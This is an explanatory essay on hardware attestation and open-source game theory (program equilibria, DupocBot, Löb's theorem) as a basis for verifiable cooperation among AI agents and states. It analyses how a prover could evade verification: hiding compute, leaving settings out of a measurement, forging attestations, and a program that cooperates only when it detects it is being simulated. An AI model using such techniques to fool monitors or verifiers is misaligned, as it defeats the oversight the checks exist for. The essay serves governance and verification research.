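# Hardware Attestation of Running Code as a Basis for Cooperation Between AI Agents and States

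## What is hardware attestation, and what problem of trust is it meant to solve?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip produces signed evidence of which hardware it is and which code it has loaded. A person or program can check that evidence remotely. Cloud companies already sell attestation as a way to assure customers that nobody has tampered with their software. Some AI governance researchers hope that AI agents, companies and even rival states could use it to rely on each other's conduct where they have little reason for trust.

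A November 2026 agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping shows the difficulty. Meeting in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this ruled out any major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both governments gain if the agreement holds, since neither wants a war started by software. But each may be tempted to break it secretly, because a command system reacts faster when it does not wait for people, and neither can look inside the other's command systems to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

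### Why a promise is not enough

Game theorists study such situations through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (keep to the restraint) or to defect (break it). Four payoffs define the game: T, the temptation, for defecting against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff", for cooperating against a defector. The only requirement, in the definition that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use, is that T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 the game looks like this, A's payoff standing first in each cell:

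| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting whatever B does, which means that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

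A promise doesn't change these payoffs, and it can even increase the incentive to defect. A player who believes the other's promise gains 2 by breaking their own, compared with a gain of 1 from defecting when they expect the other to defect.

Governments and companies deal with each other repeatedly, which can support cooperation because each side can punish the other later for cheating. This works only if each side can see what the other did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, applies the point to arms control. No higher authority enforces treaties between states, so they depend on reciprocity. A state that cannot check its rival may assume the rival is cheating and begin to cheat as well. But checking may not be enough, since the report lists the means to confirm compliance as only one of four conditions that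 favour arms control. The others are a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, and a small number of states whose consent matters.

An offer of the form "I cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will" would change the game. B could no longer get the payoff of 5 and would have to choose between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so B would do better to cooperate. Game theorists have shown that computer programs able to read one another's code can make such offers and reach a stable "program equilibrium". Outside a mathematical model, though, a player sees only what the other side chooses to send, and a defector can send a copy of a cooperative program while running something else. Attestation is a possible way to verify which program the other side is running.

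### The basic terms

In attestation, the prover is the party making a claim about its computing, and the verifier is the party checking it. Attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number computed from data of any length. With a good hash function, changing a single character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

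In attestation, the chip computes a hash of the code and settings it has loaded, called the measurement. It signs the measurement with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip's maker. The root of trust is the key or component on which every later signature depends, usually one that the maker built in.

Most current uses of hardware attestation rely on a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to that program. Phones, for example, use TEEs to guard fingerprint and face data (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). According to *AI Identity* (2026), a TEE protects code from the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the owner of the hardware. Gloria Z is more cautious in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026),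 writing that designers mainly had software attacks in mind and that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract its keys. The cautious account is the better guide here because, in an agreement between rivals, the owner of the hardware is the party under suspicion.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and the verifier has to take on faith that these parts do work correctly. The claim can still hold if software outside the base is malicious, but one serious flaw inside it may invalidate the evidence.

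### Four claims that must all hold

To get from a signed hash to a reason for cooperating, a verifier has to accept four claims:

1. This chip is genuine.
2. It runs this code.
3. This code behaves in this way.
4. Its owner cannot simply act by other means.

To back the Shenzhen agreement with attestation, each of the two governments would have to show that the chips in its command system came from a known maker, that they had loaded a particular program, that this program holds back an attack order until a person approves it, and that no other system can send the order.

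The claim that a chip is genuine depends on the maker's keys. Gloria Z explains that anyone who holds those keys could in principle produce valid reports for any code, without having the chip. The claim about which code is loaded depends on a complete measurement. If the hash does not cover a setting that affects how the program behaves, the owner can change that setting without changing the hash.

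A hash identifies a program but does not describe its behaviour. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in a TEE rented from Amazon and confirms by attestation that exactly the right software is running. The assistant, working as designed, still sends every prompt to a language model on another company's servers, outside the TEE. For AI agents, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) concludes that verified hardware is insufficient for governance, and that a verifier also needs evidence about what the agent can do. In the Shenzhen case, a program can wait for an approval signal, but no chip can establish that a human being thought about the decision before sending the signal.

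The last claim concerns more than the attested machine, because a data centre's owner could run an approved program on most of its processors and something else on the rest. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a site with 10,000 processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden part would carry out 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would restrict the scale of AI training through an agreement led by the United States and China.

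Cooperation fails if any of the four claims fails, and the payoffs determine how much doubt it can survive. Suppose B can pass off a defecting program as a cooperating one with probability q, and A defects whenever it discovers the deception in time. Cheating then gives B an average of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q, against 3 for honest cooperation, so B does better by cheating once q exceeds one half. In general, the limit on q is (R − P)/(T − P). This limit falls as the temptation T grows, so the evidence has to be better when a party can gain more by cheating. B can also choose which claim to attack, so unforgeable chips add little if B can easily hide a second set.

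### Who could cheat, and with what access

The kind of cheating a verifier should expect, and the strength of evidence it should demand, vary a good deal between the settings where people propose to use attestation.

When AI agents deal with each other, each acts for a person or firm that may want to exploit the other side. That owner chooses the agent's code, controls its machine and often has physical access to the hardware. If the agent runs on rented servers, the cloud company has that access instead. *Scaling Trust*, a research plan from the British government funding agency ARIA, gives the example of two agents that negotiate by sharing private data through hardware guaranteed to erase the data if the deal falls through. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today, but with weaker guarantees than purely cryptographic methods, which are still too slow for many purposes. It advises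 starting with hardware where little money is at stake. Some designs also account for the risk that the agent itself is untrustworthy. Omega, a system covered in the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), treats agents, models and tools as untrusted until attestation has established what they are.

Companies use attestation to prove claims to customers, and could use it with regulators. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller firm, Tinfoil, have published designs for AI services in which the customer's software checks an attestation before it sends any private data. The potential adversary is the operator of the service, who has administrative control of the machines and physical access to them. Gloria Z describes this adversary as wanting to cut corners commercially. Cameras and locked cages help stop a single dishonest employee, but offer less protection against a company that has decided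 to cheat.

Claims about AI development are harder to check than claims about a customer's data. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A blogger objected in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. Attestation could answer part of this objection. For example, the hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, wants to make it possible to check that a given set of processors is only running finished models, not training new ones. But no chip could provide evidence of when Anthropic had first meant to start.

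The existing tools may be adequate for commercial purposes. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale now for material of low to medium sensitivity.

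States checking an agreement face a far stronger opponent. The party under inspection is a government that owns the data centres or can enter them, perhaps before any inspector arrives. It has intelligence services and may have leverage over the companies that make the chips. If those companies all have their headquarters in one of the countries, the other has reason to doubt the root of trust. Harack judges that nobody designed today's commercial systems to withstand a great power, and that relying on them against the United States or China might be foolhardy. The temptation to cheat is also greatest here, so by the arithmetic above, the evidence has to be strongest where the prover is most able to corrupt it.

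### Where the idea came from

The technology began as a way to secure office computers. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance for "trusted computing", and the Trusted Computing Group took over its work in 2003. Their main product was the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores measurements of software as a computer starts up and signs them on request. Some people protested, fearing that outsiders would use such chips against a computer's owner. In 2013 Intel engineers described the design that became Software Guard Extensions, which put an isolated area for sensitive programs inside the main processor.

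Researchers soon saw that identifying a program solved only part of the problem, and work on the rest began in the 2000s. Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting to higher-level properties of software instead of the code itself, and Kil and colleagues argued that a check at start-up misses what happens while a program runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reviews this work and presents its own system, AEGIS, which attests to whether an AI agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job.

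An early proposal for extending this approach from office computers to arms control concerned nanotechnology rather than AI chips. In the late 2010s Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, considered how to detect weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. Satellites can reveal much of a nuclear programme but cannot detect a small laboratory. They suggested an automated network of monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless it detected a sign of danger that all parties had agreed on beforehand. They argued that such a network could become the basis for enforcing arms control if its software and physical arrangements were secure enough. Every party would need to confirm that the monitors were running the agreed software, and attestation could provide that confirmation.

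*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* brought these strands into AI policy in 2020, and Amodo dates the beginning of the verification field to it. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence. One of its ten recommendations was that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. TEEs then existed only on general-purpose hardware, and the accelerators that large models needed had no such protection. In one experiment the report cites, using a TEE had a modest effect on the training of a small image-recognition network. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the finished network was 90.8% accurate instead of 92.4%.

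Chip makers have since filled much of that gap for commercial reasons, and Harack notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support isolated computing of this kind. Tools for agreements between rivals have developed more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the means for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). The signatories said the necessary tools did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That November a group including Chinese and American researchers examined how the two countries might check each other's commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and called for further research and testing before the two governments could agree on an arrangement.

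## Why can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

Suppose that each of the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma writes a computer program to play for them. Each program reads the other's full code, then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists call this a program game, or an open-source game. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the theory's central concept in *Program Equilibrium*, thinking of software agents that do business over the internet. He built on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

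### The program game and its equilibria

Let run(p | q) be the action, C or D, that program p outputs when its input is the code of program q. Let u(x, y) be the payoff in the original game for a player who does x while the other does y. A player who submits p against q then gets

U(p, q) = u(run(p | q), run(q | p)).

A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing their own program:

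U(p\*, q\*) ≥ U(p, q\*) for every program p, and U(q\*, p\*) ≥ U(q, p\*) for every program q.

This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. Duclaux and colleagues also require every permitted program to eventually stop and output an action, whatever program it faces.

Programs that ignore each other's code reproduce the original game. DefectBot always defects, and two DefectBots form a program equilibrium because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pair of fixed actions that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the program game. Letting programs read each other's code can therefore add cooperative equilibria, but it does not remove the equilibrium in which both defect.

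The new equilibria exist because a player who changes programs may also change what the other side does. In the original game, A can switch from cooperating to defecting while B's choice stays the same. In the program game, switching changes A's code, which B's program reads before it acts.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the text of its opponent's code with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee described this program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of copies.

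When both players submit CliqueBot, each program finds a match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. A then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so even the best deviation leaves A 2 points worse off. The same is true for B. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no outside authority enforces a promise.

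The equilibrium is fragile, however. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs only in a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. It also defects against a version in another programming language. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, adds that an extra space would also break cooperation, as would writing the same rule in a different order, such as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate".

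Players who can talk beforehand could agree on one exact text, as governments negotiating a treaty might. They could also give their programs a list of acceptable partners. But Barasz and colleagues object that people, rather than the program, would then have to do all the reasoning about who belongs on the list. Attestation has a similar weakness when a verifier only compares a measurement with an expected hash. A security update to the other side's software changes the hash, even if the new version is equally cooperative.

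### Unfair deals and threats

Programs that compare texts can support far more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a description of every payoff that players can reach in equilibrium. In the statement by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

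- It is feasible, which means that the players could produce it on average if each chose actions at random with some fixed probabilities, independently of the others.
- It is individually rational, which means that each player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that the theorem holds even for a game played only once. The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program plays its part of an agreed plan if the other program is the agreed one, and otherwise plays a strategy that holds the other player to the minimax value.

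In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1, since a player who faces a defector can do no better than defect. Any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least 1 is therefore an equilibrium outcome, including some very unequal ones. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time and B's always cooperates, but each defects if the other's text differs from the exact text it was written to match. A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

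The same threat to defect can thus protect either an even split or an exploitative one. Timing can decide who benefits. If A publishes a program first and cannot change it afterwards, B has to choose between a payoff of 1.5 and a payoff of 1. If both players submit such programs at the same time, each written to secure 4 for its own player, neither program's condition is met and both players get 1. Transparency makes commitments credible, but the players still need another way to agree on which commitments to make.

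### Cooperating after finding a proof

A less fragile program would check what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Barasz and colleagues describe such a program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. FairBot can use these axioms to reason about programs because any program's text can be encoded as a number.

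No computer could run FairBot as defined, because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that a computer could run in principle, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) checks every possible proof of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it defects.

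Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate, so DupocBot never gets the sucker's payoff of 0.

When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, but this is much harder to see. Each will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. It looks as if this would lead to an endless regress, with both searches running out and both programs defecting. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, around 95% guessed that it would defect.

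The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ p for "the system proves p", and □p for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of p exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove □p → p, meaning "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. So even a reliable system can prove □p → p only for statements it can already prove, though one might expect it to do so for every statement, including false ones.

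The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then p". In symbols, ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p).
2. If Ψ has a proof, then so does □Ψ → p. The system can also verify the proof of Ψ, which gives it a proof of □Ψ. Together these give a proof of p. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so ⊢ □Ψ → □p.
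3. The theorem assumes that ⊢ □p → p. Combined with step 2, this gives ⊢ □Ψ → p. But that statement is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, ⊢ □Ψ. With ⊢ □Ψ → p from step 3, this gives ⊢ p.

DupocBot needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in 2016. Let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters, and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form used by Duclaux and colleagues, if the proof system can prove □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some value, then p[k] has a proof of at most k characters for all large enough k.

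The argument for two DupocBots now takes only a few steps:

1. Let p[k] be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)".
2. By its code, DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters. So □ₖp[k] → p[k] is true, and the system can prove it by following the code.
3. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p[k] has a proof of at most k characters when k is large enough.
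4. Both programs search all proofs up to that length, so both find one and cooperate.

This pair is also a program equilibrium. If a player switches to another program and DupocBot still cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, and the player gets 3 as before. If DupocBot defects, the player gets at most 1.

The two programs need not have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show this for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "it is provable that". The programs' code implies □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give proofs of both statements, and so would make both programs cooperate. This implication meets the condition for Löb's theorem, so the proof system proves "A and B". The programs may even use different programming languages and, within limits, different axioms.

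The result also holds when neither program is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues consider programs that cooperate with probability q after proving that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When k is large and q is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.95, that is at least 90% of the time.

The main practical obstacle is the time needed to find a proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length if a program tries every string of characters. Critch and colleagues observe that the order of the search does not matter, and that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the right proof came first. That suggests players could send a proof along with their code, so that the other side only has to check it. The approach still requires code that someone can prove things about, which may rule out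 large neural networks.

Barasz and colleagues also regard FairBot as too generous. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could help cooperation in a population, because if PrudentBots drive out the CooperateBots, DefectBots have nobody left to exploit.

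### When a trusting program meets a suspicious one

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only against programs that defect against it.

Two such programs defect against each other when k is large. Löb's theorem applies here as well, with p[k] now the statement that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy. A proof of that statement would make it true, so for large k the proof exists and both programs find it. With a very small k they cooperate, because their searches are too short to prove anything.

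Critch and colleagues warn that two human institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their records to each other, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt a DupocBot-like policy before revealing their inner workings. For states, this would mean agreeing, before they let inspectors in, to cooperate on positive evidence of compliance instead of cooperating until someone finds evidence of cheating.

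The outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot was an open problem until November 2026. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and they had most of an argument for it. Swapping the actions C and D throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. If the swap also reversed every outcome, the two programs would have to take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But the swap leaves the proof checker unchanged. A proof about cooperation might be longer than the matching proof about defection, in which case one program's search could succeed where the other's failed.

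Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying the proof system exactly. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, with an axiom that makes one of them 0 and the other 1 but leaves open which. Swapping the symbols in any valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. In this system the symmetry argument works, and DupocBot defects against CupodBot for every k, so DupocBot's owner gets 5 and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

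The group wrote this and their other proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and statements. The table gives the results for four of the programs when k is large, converted to the standard payoffs. Each number is the payoff to the owner of the program on the left.

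| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four opponents. A program can get a payoff of at most 3 against DupocBot, and only by cooperating with it.

The formal work also revealed a mistake. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and listed as an easy exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against every program. A proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the first half of that statement would be false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem this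 means the proof exists. A program meant only to guard against exploitation thus behaves like DefectBot. Specialists misjudged this program even though it was only a few lines long and they had its full code, which is a reason for caution about judging much larger programs by reading them.

Among twelve programs, the group settled the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit of k characters, that another program's search of the same length will fail. Logicians do not yet know how long such proofs have to be.

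### Which equilibrium players would reach

Because good and bad equilibria both exist, Duclaux and colleagues also examined which ones a population of programs would settle into. They used eight programs, including the four in the table, and payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The equilibria fell into three groups. One had full cooperation, one had full defection, and in the third, players chose programs at random and both cooperated with probability 11/18.

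The researchers then simulated a process in which programs become more common when they earn more than the average. All the random starting populations ended in full cooperation, compared with 97.5% when the library had ten programs. DupocBot was important to this result, since both players used it with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

This result is encouraging for settings where many agents meet often and their owners copy whatever works. It is weaker evidence about two governments that each write one program and may get no second chance. The simulation also left out the sort of threat described above, because all eight programs choose their actions without randomness and so could not demand the split of 4 to 1.5.

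### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. But two programs that simulate each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program called grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

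When two copies meet, each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another run. Let N be the expected number of runs, counting the first. The first run starts a second with probability 1 − ε, and the second follows the same rule, so it leads to N runs on average, counting itself. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, each player's program needs ten runs on average. The last run always cooperates, and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld compares this to "tit for tat" in a repeated game, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

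Raising ε makes the program faster, but raising it too far makes the program exploitable. Suppose B submits grounded FairBot with ε = 0.4. If A's program always defects, B's program cooperates 40% of the time, and A gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 A would get by cooperating. In general, a program that always defects gets 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε is greater than 1/2.

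But A can do better by defecting only sometimes. Let A's program defect with probability d. B's program simulates A's with probability 1 − ε, and finds a defection in a fraction d of those simulations, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. The simulated choice and the real one are independent, which means that A may defect in reality while the simulation finds cooperation. Adding up the four possible outcomes, A's average payoff is

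3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

For small d the last term hardly matters, and A gains from defecting whenever 3ε − 1 is positive. Grounded FairBot is therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, A does best by defecting one time in six, which breaks the equilibrium for a tiny gain, to an average payoff of about 3.017.

The limit of 1/3 comes from comparing what A gains and loses by defecting rarely. A gains T − R = 2 when it defects and B cooperates. However, each unit of d also raises the probability that B defects by 1 − ε, and A loses R − S = 3 each time B does. Deviating therefore doesn't benefit A if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a looser limit of 2/3, but for a game in which T is 4 instead of 5. If T rises to 6 while the other payoffs stay the same, no positive ε works.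 CliqueBot and DupocBot have no such limit because they respond to the opponent's program rather than to a random sample of its behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that A's program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 5.

A program can simulate its opponent without anyone having to understand the opponent's code. But simulation can fail with more than two players. If each program simulates two opponents, each of those simulations may start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below 1/2, the process then has a positive chance of never ending. In their solution, each program draws a random number of "rounds" and then controls the random numbers that its simulated opponents receive, so that those opponents always have fewer rounds left. The programs store the results of earlier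 simulations to avoid repeating them, which keeps the expected running time finite.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem close to Tennenholtz's for programs that simulate each other and all have access to the same random numbers. These programs can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that comparing texts can.

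Cooper and colleagues give a counterexample in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who alone tries to steal the gold gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does. Stopping a thief this way takes two pirates, but without shared random numbers their programs detect a theft independently, so often only one of them hires the lawyer. A pirate whose program steals three times in four can still average more than 10 pieces, even if the other two punish by stealing instead of hiring the lawyer. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs relying on simulation alone can sustain the even split, apart from programs that might punish an opponent by never finishing. An agreement among several states that relied on simulation might therefore need a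 source of random numbers that no member controlled.

### Do different cooperative programs get along?

CliqueBot fails to cooperate when two well-meaning authors write different code, but some other programs can. Oesterheld compared four in a 2022 paper: DupocBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot, and one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. He proved that every pairing of the four results in mutual cooperation, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The result requires PrudentBot to tolerate opponents that, like grounded FairBot, occasionally cooperate with DefectBot.

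DupocBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, even though DupocBot relies on proofs and grounded FairBot on simulation. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, then DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, grounded FairBot simulates it and copies its cooperation. So if there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. With the standard payoffs, this pair is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

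The result for PrudentBot is less certain for programs that a computer could run, because Oesterheld's proof assumes no limit on the length of the proofs PrudentBot can use. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version with such a limit, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the unsolved question about proof length.

Researchers also lack a formal definition of robustness, which Oesterheld told Filan is still an intuitive idea in this field. Small differences in a program's wording clearly should not matter, but differences in behaviour are harder to judge. If one side's program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, it is unclear how severely the other side's program should respond. States would face the same difficulty in an agreement that had to allow for accidents and minor breaches.

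## What happens when agents see only part of each other's code?

DupocBot cooperates after proving that its opponent cooperates. The proof requires the opponent's full code, which few real agents would have. A company may let outsiders query its AI model but keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) secret. Two agents may know only that the same developer trained them both. An attestation reports a hash, which identifies a program to someone who already has a copy but gives anyone else very little information.

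### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to these cases with a transparency map, a rule stating what one program learns about another. When B submits program q, A's program no longer receives q itself. It receives τ_A(q), a belief that assigns a probability to each program B might have submitted. B's program receives τ_B(p) in the same way. If A submits p and B submits q, A's payoff is

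U(p, q) = u(run(p | τ_A(q)), run(q | τ_B(p))).

As before, a pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing their own. But switching programs now affects the other side only if it changes the belief that the other program receives.

If the map always puts probability 1 on the program the other side submitted, the players have full transparency. If it produces the same belief whatever the other side submits, they are playing the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is an equilibrium under every map, because a program that always defects ignores its input.

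Comparing hashes falls between these extremes. Suppose A has a copy of one approved program and checks whether B's measurement matches that program's hash. If it does, A's program can assign probability 1 to B running it. If it doesn't, B might be running any other program. CliqueBot needs only this yes-or-no result to decide whether to cooperate.

### Deviations that the other side cannot detect

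Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about when partial information is useless. It depends on whether players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. Player A has undetectable deviations if, for every permitted program p, every belief μ that A's program might receive, and every action x, there is a permitted program r such that:

- τ_B(r) = τ_B(p), so B's program receives the same belief about r as about p; and
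- run(r | μ) = x, so r takes action x when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player chooses a program or an action at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

1. Suppose (p, q) is a program equilibrium in which A's program plays a and B's plays b.
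2. Let x be A's best reply to b in the original game. By assumption, A could submit a program r that looks the same as p to B's program and plays x.
3. B's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still play b. A would get u(x, b).
4. Since (p, q) is an equilibrium, A cannot gain from this switch, so a must already be a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to B, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any such equilibrium survives in the program game, because the players can submit programs that always take those actions.

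Steps 1 to 4 use only A's undetectable deviations, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one side can hide its behaviour. If A can deviate undetectably, A's program must defect in any equilibrium. B would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so B's program defects too. An agreement that opens one government's systems to inspection but not the other's would fail in the same way.

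If the measurement leaves out a setting, the owner can use that setting to deviate in this way without being detected. A complete measurement would prevent this. Removing undetectable deviations does not guarantee cooperation, because the players still have to choose programs that respond to what they see.

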